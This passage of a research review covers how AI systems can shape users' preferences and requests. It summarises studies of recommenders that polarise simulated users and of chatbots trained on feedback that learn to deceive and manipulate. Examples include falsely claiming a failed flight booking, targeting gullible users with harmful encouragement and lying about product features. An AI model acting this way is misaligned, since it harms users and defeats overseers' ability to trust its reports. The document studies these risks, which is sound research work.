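Clickbait shows why making the system optimize only one step ahead isn't enough to solve the problem. A misleading headline earns a high score now but disillusions the reader, who gives lower scores from then on. A system with a one-step horizon will serve clickbait to any reader who still trusts it, because the lower scores come later. With a longer horizon, the system would serve the ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

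A longer horizon also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence, such as forming a habit, so no horizon length is safe in general. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video service picks each video by predicting how much longer the user will watch in that session. It looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. But if engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-term planner would find. The same argument would apply to an assistant that picked each reply by predicting whether the user would come back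 next week.

### Whose evaluation should count

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, a designer can change whose scores the AI maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. Some of them look better than they are if we consider only Bob's case, so it helps to add Derek's, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score every step of that life at −10.

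The table shows what the AI would do under each objective if Bob starts as a sceptic and the horizon is long.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
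| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are, with all influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
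| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Real-time reward is the objective under which the AI converted Bob in the arithmetic above. It has some appeal, since people score each moment as they live through it, but it rewards the AI for producing people who give high scores. Final reward is even more permissive. People often understand events better in retrospect, but this objective counts only the scores given by the final version of the person. The AI therefore gains by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the sceptic's −100 no longer counts.

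An AI that optimizes initial reward can hold people to the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging them even if he was bound to question them later. Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change what a person wants, even though an AI that ignores later preferences would seem to have no reason to do so. In Derek's case, the AI satisfies his original ambition by turning him into someone who no longer has it, then keeps him writing poems.

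Natural shifts reward avoids some of Charlie's problem because it uses the scores of the people he would have become without the AI. But it gives the AI no credit for helping people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It also doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious. Constrained real-time reward protects both Derek and Bob by requiring that people's cognitive states develop exactly as they would have under inaction. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy that meets this requirement.

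Myopic reward has the clickbait problem and also rules out help that takes planning. Privileged reward uses the scores of one version of the person, perhaps a calm and well-informed one. Someone has to pick that version, and the AI may still turn the person into somebody else to satisfy it, as it does if the designer picks ambitious Derek.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could result rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any policy if one version rates another higher and no version rates that other policy lower. This extends the economists' idea of judging a change by both earlier and later tastes. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying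 stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor either way. Such agreement is rare, and an objection from a single possible version, however odd, is enough to stop the AI.

### Doing what people ask, as an objective

Under the rule "Fulfil each request as it arrives", the person's current preferences decide what the assistant does. The rule most resembles myopic reward if the assistant considers only the current request. It becomes a form of real-time reward if a developer trains the assistant to fulfil as many requests as possible over months of use. The assistant then has Bob's problem, since it can do better by influencing users to ask for things it does well.

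Carroll and colleagues find current training methods similarly hard to classify. Developers commonly train language models to give replies that people rate highly. If we count each whole reply as one step, this resembles myopic reward, because the model is trained to optimise only its next reply. If we count each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step, it looks more like final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it, by which time it may have flattered or persuaded them.

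An assistant that did exactly what people asked could avoid these problems, since it would follow a rule rather than maximise an objective such as people's future scores. But a request leaves many details open, including how to word the answer, which options to list and whether to offer something afterwards. If developers settle those details by training on people's reactions, the assistant does have an objective.

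Choosing among the eight objectives already seems to be a judgement about welfare, because the choice determines whether the AI would make the offer to the ten lamp buyers who acquired a taste for interiors. The redesign was a loss by their earlier tastes and a gain by their later ones. Initial reward and ParetoUD would rule out the offer. Final reward would favour it, and so would real-time reward, since the buyers would score the redesign after their tastes had changed.

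Mathematical structure alone can't determine whether an AI should influence what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even on her tired days. Her case has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so an objective that depends only on that structure has to treat them alike, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

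Even if we make the person's cognitive state part of the state of the world and use one scoring rule for everything, we still have to decide which version of the person scores each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that we can always rewrite the problem this way, as an ordinary Markov decision process, once someone has chosen an objective. The most obvious choice is real-time reward.

A developer has to decide which version of a person counts when choosing an AI's objective, but can decide on grounds of authority rather than welfare. A bank follows a customer's latest instruction because the money is hers, and it doesn't need to compare her present self with her past one. An assistant could likewise defer to what the user asks for now.

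That defence requires abandoning the proxy claim. It also gives no guidance on offers, which may affect what the customer wants when she gives the instruction. We trust the bank's rule partly because the bank did not influence her change of mind.

### Learning what someone wants by asking

Everything so far assumes that the AI knows how each version of a person would score each outcome. A real assistant has to find this out, often by asking. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it.

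In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer determines the child's goal. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine. The possible problems depend on how each parent would answer.

If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, then asking either one reveals something that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, because the agent's behaviour changes which reward function it should expect to end up with. In symbols, a process is unriggable only if

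Σ P(*h* | policy) × E[*R* | *h*]

is the same for every policy, where *h* runs over the possible histories of questions and answers, and E[*R* | *h*] is the average reward function that the agent would hold after each. The condition must also hold from any point partway through.

In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But the parents may disagree, so the answer can depend on whom the child asks, which makes the process influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it aims for a black victory if it plays white and a white victory if it plays black. With or without the swap, each goal has a probability of one half,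 so the swap rigs nothing. The agent should still make it, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Rigging can be worse, because it can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the parents disagree as before, and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point whatever the right career is. The agent asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Yet it could have had 10 by the banker's standard, and it is also 1 point worse off by the doctor's standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice. A riggable process doesn't always lead to one under the existing rewards, but it always would under some relabelling of the reward functions.

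They also built a small grid world in which the agent can avoid asking. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its learning rule treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. So it asks neither parent and goes straight for the banker's money. It earns 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

The assistant that writes good letters but can't make phone calls could do something similar. If it has reason to think a user wants someone to ring their insurer, it may have a better record of fulfilled requests if it never asks what the user wants done.

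Armstrong and colleagues assume that the answer determines the goal, as it does in request-based helpfulness. They show that if the agent can also affect the answer, it can give itself an easier goal. They propose tying the goal to an answer that the agent can't affect. They compare this to telling an AI to pursue the goal that someone would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

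For an assistant, this would mean serving the requests that people would have made without it, which nobody can observe. The rule would also ignore some of the best requests people make, such as when someone asks for a window blind after learning from the assistant that glare causes headaches. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as they can with an assistant that takes new instructions all day.

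### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A designer could also let the assistant respond to what people actually come to want, but stop it from gaining by changing their wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say how it should be and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. They suggest that people's preferences and political beliefs are delicate.

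Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. In a recommender system, one arrow runs from the system's action to the user's preferences, and another runs from those preferences to the reward. The system can gain by controlling the preferences only if both arrows exist. They therefore score each action as if the preferences had developed as they would under some default action, while counting all the action's other effects. The real preferences may still change, but the change doesn't affect the score.

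They illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. An assistant trained in this way would help someone who had taken up birdwatching, but would get no reward for having got them interested in it.

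An AI can still influence what people want after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method is safe only if the system is stable, meaning that its side effects are unlikely to be bad when it isn't trying to cause them. They found that preferences in a simulated recommender drifted even when the recommendations were random. Because a system can shift preferences without trying to, Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects. They also class the path-specific method with natural shifts reward, so the Derek example is a problem for it too.

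The designer also has to estimate how preferences would have developed under the default action. Beyond a single step, the designer can't learn this from experiments alone and needs a simulation or further assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender, they protected users' preferences but allowed the system to build users' loyalty through good service.

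The same decision about what to treat as delicate would affect how an assistant could help the lamp buyers who had worked in bad light for years. The assistant can get credit for telling them about the light if only their wants are treated as delicate. If their beliefs are too, the method gives it no credit for telling them, and so no reason to do it. To make that decision well, the designer needs a view about which changes count as learning and which count as steering.

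### Advice as a reference point

Advice can also change what people ask for without changing their lasting tastes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled someone who finds it worse to be wrong after ignoring a recommendation than after receiving none. They had in mind judges and doctors, who may fear an audit or a scandal if they overrule an algorithm. They also pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A recommendation can set the point from which people measure their losses.

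In the model, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. Choosing safe when all would have been well costs *c*₁, and choosing risky when things go badly costs *c*₂. Without any recommendation, they should take the risk if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends the safe option, and being wrong against its advice feels worse by an amount Δ. The person takes the risk only if the probability is at most

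*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

A man is deciding whether to buy a repair plan for his boiler. The plan wastes £100 if the boiler keeps working, and going without it costs him £300 if the boiler breaks, so he should decline if the chance of a breakdown is 25% or less. But his assistant has recommended the plan, and if he ignored it and the boiler broke, his self-reproach would feel like losing another £400. This lowers the threshold for declining to 100/800, or 12.5%. After taking account of everything the recommendation tells him, he puts the chance of a breakdown at 20%. Declining then has an expected cost of £60, and the plan has one of £80. He still asks for the plan, because the prospect of self-reproach makes declining feel like an expected cost of £140.

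In this model, a recommendation improves decisions by providing information but worsens them by changing the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the effect on the threshold gets stronger, people follow the advice more often and the expected loss increases. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. This can't happen if people treat a recommendation purely as information and interpret it correctly.

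McLaughlin and Spiess's model has a clear standard of welfare because they count only the outcome, leaving out the pain of having ignored advice even though it affects the decision. This makes sense for a judge, whose embarrassment matters less than the defendant's liberty. It is harder to justify for the man with the boiler, since the self-reproach would be his own. If it counts, the plan is the better choice for him once he has heard the advice, and the assistant was at fault for giving that advice. Either way, we can't tell from his request for the plan whether the assistant helped him.

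McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should make a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily, and should sometimes say "don't know" or stay silent when it is least certain. Silence gives people less information, but it lets them use what they know themselves. The man may have heard his boiler knocking all last winter or had it serviced in the spring, and the assistant doesn't know about either.

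## Simulations and training experiments

The proofs about Bob and Derek concern the best policy for an objective, but training doesn't always find the best policy. Researchers have therefore trained systems on simulated users to see whether ordinary training methods find the policies that change people. Unlike a company with real customers, they can also run the same user twice, with and without the system's influence, and count exactly what the system induced.

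### A worse prediction that pays off later

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for changes that a system causes in its own inputs. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better. Its score can also rise because its users have become easier to predict, after it changed their interests or drove the less predictable ones away. The shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works also changes the data it receives, because drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen.

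Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The recommender's incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present whenever such users lower its score. Training that only compares each prediction with the click that follows can hide this incentive, and a different training method can reveal it even if the scoring stays the same.

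In their supervised-learning test for this, which they call a unit test, the system predicts two random numbers at each step and loses points equal to the squared error of each prediction. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. One number, the steady one, always has a variance of 1. The other, the switchable one, normally has a variance of σ², but it will be exactly zero at the next step if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the steady number.

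A system that always predicts zero loses 1 + σ² points per step on average. If it always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the steady number, it loses about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on that number, but from the second step onwards it loses nothing on the other. When σ² is 1, the worse prediction cuts the average loss from 2 to about 1.25. In general, it adds about 0.25 to the loss at the current step and removes σ² from the loss at the next, so it lowers the average loss whenever σ² is above about 0.25.

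Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, so it treats a prediction of 0.5 as a mistake. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 has an easier number to predict when the copies are compared, so it is more likely to survive. Large populations often failed the test, especially when the comparisons were frequent.

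In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it without a population. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, and the rewards for the two were about equal. A developer can therefore set a system's horizon to a single step and still get behaviour that increases later rewards.

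To remove the advantage, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the copies through separate environments. If a copy makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever copy arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten copies and a comparison at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

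Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The simulation assumed that seeing a topic in the top position always increases a user's interest in it, and that users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. Some shift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed the extra shift.

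The same kind of selection can happen without any special algorithm. A developer might release several versions of an assistant each month and keep the one that fulfils the most requests. If one version's suggestions happen to lead people towards requests it handles well, the developer will tend to keep that version, although nobody trained it to influence anyone.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

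Engineers sometimes deliberately train a recommender to pursue long-term results. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) asked whether such a recommender would learn to change its users' opinions to get more clicks later, which they call user tampering.

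In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each user receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is defined by three numbers, the chances of clicking on a post from each source. The strongly left-wing user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others. The simulation has one rule for how people change, loosely based on research into social media. A post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

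In one experiment, a Q-learning recommender was trained on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It spent the first quarter of a session with left-wing users mostly showing them centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their political leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. By then these users had become more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training set.

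The detour can increase the total number of clicks. If nothing changed, the strongly left-wing user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing posts. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring that user to the 75% limit, the user would click on 16 or 17 of the remaining 22 left-wing posts.

The recommender may not have gained much by tampering, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. The crude rule earned similar totals. Some of its random posts came from the opposing side, so it must also have polarised some users by accident, and the comparison therefore doesn't show what a recommender with no influence would earn. But when they repeated the training, the recommender kept learning the deliberate strategy.

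Kasirzadeh and Evans examined published remedies for a related problem, in which an agent corrupts its own reward function. They argued that most of these remedies don't transfer to user tampering, where the reward function still counts clicks correctly but the user has changed. A form of initial reward, the objective that can hold people to the preferences they started with, might carry over. They did not test a penalty for tampering.

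Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. Their simulated users drift towards preferences that suit what they expect the recommender to show them. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users strongly towards one such set of preferences. A short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far.

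The penalised recommender's objective gave equal weight to three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In the terms of the earlier comparison, this adds initial reward and a version of natural shifts reward to real-time reward. The table gives the average total value to users of the items they chose.

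| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With a long horizon, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but the value of the items users chose, judged by their initial tastes, rose from slightly negative to positive. The penalised recommender's higher sum is weak evidence that it is better, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

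A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated records of what users saw and chose. They used this model to train new recommenders and to predict their effects before release. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, and its estimate of the penalised one's sum was nearly right. But for the unpenalised recommender, the one a company would most need to catch, it estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

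Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that their deliberately cautious penalty can also apply to harmless changes.

### Chatbots trained for approval

By 2024, researchers were running similar experiments on language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, then learned from their ratings before the next round.

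The study used four settings. In one, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approve if it encourages them. In another, users ask political questions and approve if the chatbot agrees with them. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour and to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The other two settings come closer to the shaping of requests. In one, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would do it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the other, more plausible setting, a user asked for a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to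 claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried instead to talk the user out of the trip, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the user gave up the trip, there was no longer a request left unfulfilled.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice, which was the way to earn the most approval. It still did so when the descriptions contained a different cue that did not mention gullibility. This is hard to notice from outside, since someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

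Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to discouraging people from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

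These results show that a model can learn such behaviour from ratings alone, within a few rounds of training. They come from small models that are now old, and the simulated users were written to be exploitable, so they don't measure how often current assistants behave this way.

Later work has looked for remedies and for milder versions of the problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants for buyers who can't see what the products offer, such as a buyer who needs a television with 8K resolution. When simulated buyers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered their actual benefit below zero, and the assistant learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed this to the raters before they rated the assistant. An assistant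 trained this way told the buyer that none of the televisions had 8K.

The experimenters also tested both assistants on 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the first assistant's rating was 2.65, with 64% of buyers regretting their purchase, while the second's was 3.71, with 23% regretting it. The experimenters had told participants what they needed, so this is a clear failure of the proxy claim, like the laptop warranty case. Hindsight would help less if an assistant had talked someone into wanting 8K, because it has the same weakness as final reward.

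*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a 2025 experiment in a live product, in which the model trained hardest to earn "Love" reactions began, as a side effect, to end conversations unnecessarily. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) leaves out exploitable users. Its simulated users either praise something the answer really contains or express harmless preferences about style, and they accept refusals without complaint. The paper argues that a model that keeps updating itself on benign material can still gradually become misaligned. If so, screening out gullible users and harmful requests would not be enough to prevent misalignment.

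### Steering by the choice of question

An assistant can influence a person's choice through the questions it asks, without changing what they want or telling them anything false. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a shopping assistant. Each simulated shopper has fixed, private weights for three product features and answers one question honestly. A separate recommender then uses that answer to choose between two products, without knowing that either has a sponsor.

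In one of Li's examples, headphones A cost 103 and score 9 out of 10 on one feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Headphones B cost 114 and score 4, 10 and 6 on the same features. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" It doesn't ask about the first feature, on which A is better.

One shopper puts 68% of the weight on that missing feature, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. Another puts 22% on the missing feature and 68% on comfort. Both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", so nothing in the conversation distinguishes them, and a recommender that follows the answer gives both of them B. Li's scale adds up the weighted features and subtracts a little for a higher price. On that scale, B is the better choice for the second shopper (0.80, against 0.53 for A) but the worse one for the first (about 0.52, against 0.76 for A).

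Li compared three sets of instructions to the assistant across 40 cases. When the instructions told the assistant to ask a useful, neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate was also 40% when the instructions mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the assistant to stay helpful, and the assistant still asked about both features that mattered in 39 cases. When the instructions told it to leave out the rival's strength, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time. Compared with the neutral question, this left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off.

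A mild commercial motive had no effect here, and only an explicit instruction caused harm. A simple statistical recommender gave almost the same result as the language model, so the harm came from the questions, whichever system then made the recommendation. An AI judge that checked 20 of the slanted conversations found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five of the shoppers had clearly received the worse product. The judge did notice that the questions were one-sided when it had to assess them separately.

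Li also tried a safeguard that accepts a recommendation only if it would be nearly the best for every shopper who could have given that answer. Otherwise, the assistant must ask a neutral question. After slanted questions, the safeguard needed the extra question in 60% of cases, and the results were then no better than if the assistant had asked the neutral question at the start. This solution still relies on somebody knowing which features to ask about, which is easy with three features but much harder with a home office.

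### How much the simulated user decides

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, built a political recommender like the one that learned to polarise people, but with different assumptions about users. Each user's belief is a point on a line from −1, far left, to 1, far right. If *d* is the distance from the user's belief to the slant of a post, the post moves the belief in proportion to

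*d*(1 − *d*²).

A post attracts users less than 1 away and repels those further away. For a user at −0.5, a neutral post at 0 gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, a pull towards the centre. A post at 0.8 gives 1.3 × (1 − 1.69), or about −0.9, a stronger push to the left. Users also leave if the recommendations bore them.

In this simulation, a recommender that earned a point for every click shifted beliefs little on average. It mostly gathered people around the two peaks where opinion was already concentrated, and fewer ended up with extreme views. Sparr also trained a recommender that earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, which drove users to both ends of the political spectrum. Users clicked on 60% of the first recommender's posts and 59% of the second's, so a company that watched only the click-through rate would hardly have noticed the difference.

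The two political simulations differ in other ways, including session length, so the rule about belief may not explain all of the contrast between their results. Still, the contrast is a reason not to read either result as a forecast. The researcher chooses how the simulated people change, and a simulation can show that, if people change that way, an objective rewards changing them and a training method finds a way to do so.

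Some researchers now try to learn that part from data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulated user on large-scale engagement records, and its predictions improve with more of a person's history, from 10 past interactions up to 150. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulated user for replies that an AI judge can't distinguish from the real person's. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, are hopeful about such methods, citing evidence that language models can reproduce aspects of human thinking. Li cites other studies that found simulated users to be unreliable stand-ins for people.

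Even a very good imitation of this kind is not enough to identify an induced request, because that requires knowing what the person would have asked for under a different history. The imitation predicts what someone with a given history will do next, but the records contain only one history for each person. A simulated lamp buyer could sound exactly like the real one in every message and still incorrectly predict whether she would have asked for a redesign if nobody had offered it.

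## Experiments on how suggestions, options and questions change requests

Researchers can randomly assign people to assistants that behave differently, then compare what the groups go on to ask for, write or accept. A clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the assistant's behaviour caused it. Researchers compare groups because they can't rerun a real person's history, as they can a simulated user's.

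Random assignment also rules out a change in who is asking, provided few people drop out. But what people know, what they wrongly believe, what they want and how much effort a request takes can still change. Most experiments on assistants let several of these vary at once.

### Questions before the answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's questions about what people want affect their later requests. They recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements. Everyone sent the assistant the same prewritten request. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions with two options each, then answered based on their choices. For the other half, the software picked between the same options at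 random and the assistant answered straight away.

Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke one requirement. In the smart-lock task, the brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to fit the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty answer matched that choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants then either accepted the answer or wrote a request to change it.

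| Share of answers | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrote a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Participant asked for something more to their taste | 19% | 11% |
| Participant accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Participant accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Participant named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |

The drop in requests about taste counts in favour of the questions, since an assistant that knows someone wants to fit their own lock can get that part right the first time. The rise in accepted faulty answers is harder to interpret, since without the questions some people probably rejected a faulty answer only because it didn't suit them, not because they noticed the fault.

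How often people named the fault is a better measure because it doesn't depend on taste. The overall drop, from 38% without questions to 30% with them, could be chance, but it was concentrated in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People named the fault only 23% of the time when it lay in one of those parts, compared with 37% when it lay elsewhere, which is almost the same as the rate without questions.

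Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. After answering a question about installation, people may feel that installation is settled, or they may recognise their own choice in the paragraph and assume that the rest of it is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because answering a question always changed the assistant's answer too. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on average reading the assistant's answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also felt less need to double-check it, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more.

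The requirements stayed fixed and visible throughout, so a change in what people wanted is a poor explanation for why they didn't notice that delivery would be late. The explanation that fits best is that they wrongly believed the answer met the brief. People left the faulty paragraph alone 92% of the time when they later said they hadn't noticed the fault, compared with 24% when they said they had. But the assistant had told them nothing false about the lock, and its answer stated the two-week delivery time.

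Participants also rated these questions nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Li's simulated shoppers ended up with worse products because the assistant asked about the wrong features, but here even fair questions had a drawback.

The participants weren't going to live with the lock, and might have read more carefully if they had been. Because everyone sent the same first request, we can't tell whether questions change what people ask for at the start. Everyone who got a particular question also saw the same two options, so the experiment tested the effect of asking questions, not of which options a menu includes.

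Other features of an answer also affect follow-ups. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were more likely to write a follow-up question when their own answer differed from the model's. Zheng and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A developer who treats the absence of a follow-up as success would therefore sometimes reward the assistant for answers people had stopped checking.

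### Suggestions and the range of ideas

Suggestions can change what a group of people asks for even when each person is happy with the result. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Someone might next ask an assistant to develop such an idea, although the idea itself isn't a request.

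In three groups, people wrote a first idea alone and then worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The model rewrote the idea for one group. For another, it suggested three alternatives and later three ways to develop the chosen one. For the third, it supplied facts and an analogy from another field, then asked questions. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI.

To measure diversity, Maier and colleagues used a language model to convert each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated how far that list was from the average for the other ideas in its group. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas' quality.

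| Group | Change in diversity from people's own first ideas | Diversity of final ideas | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
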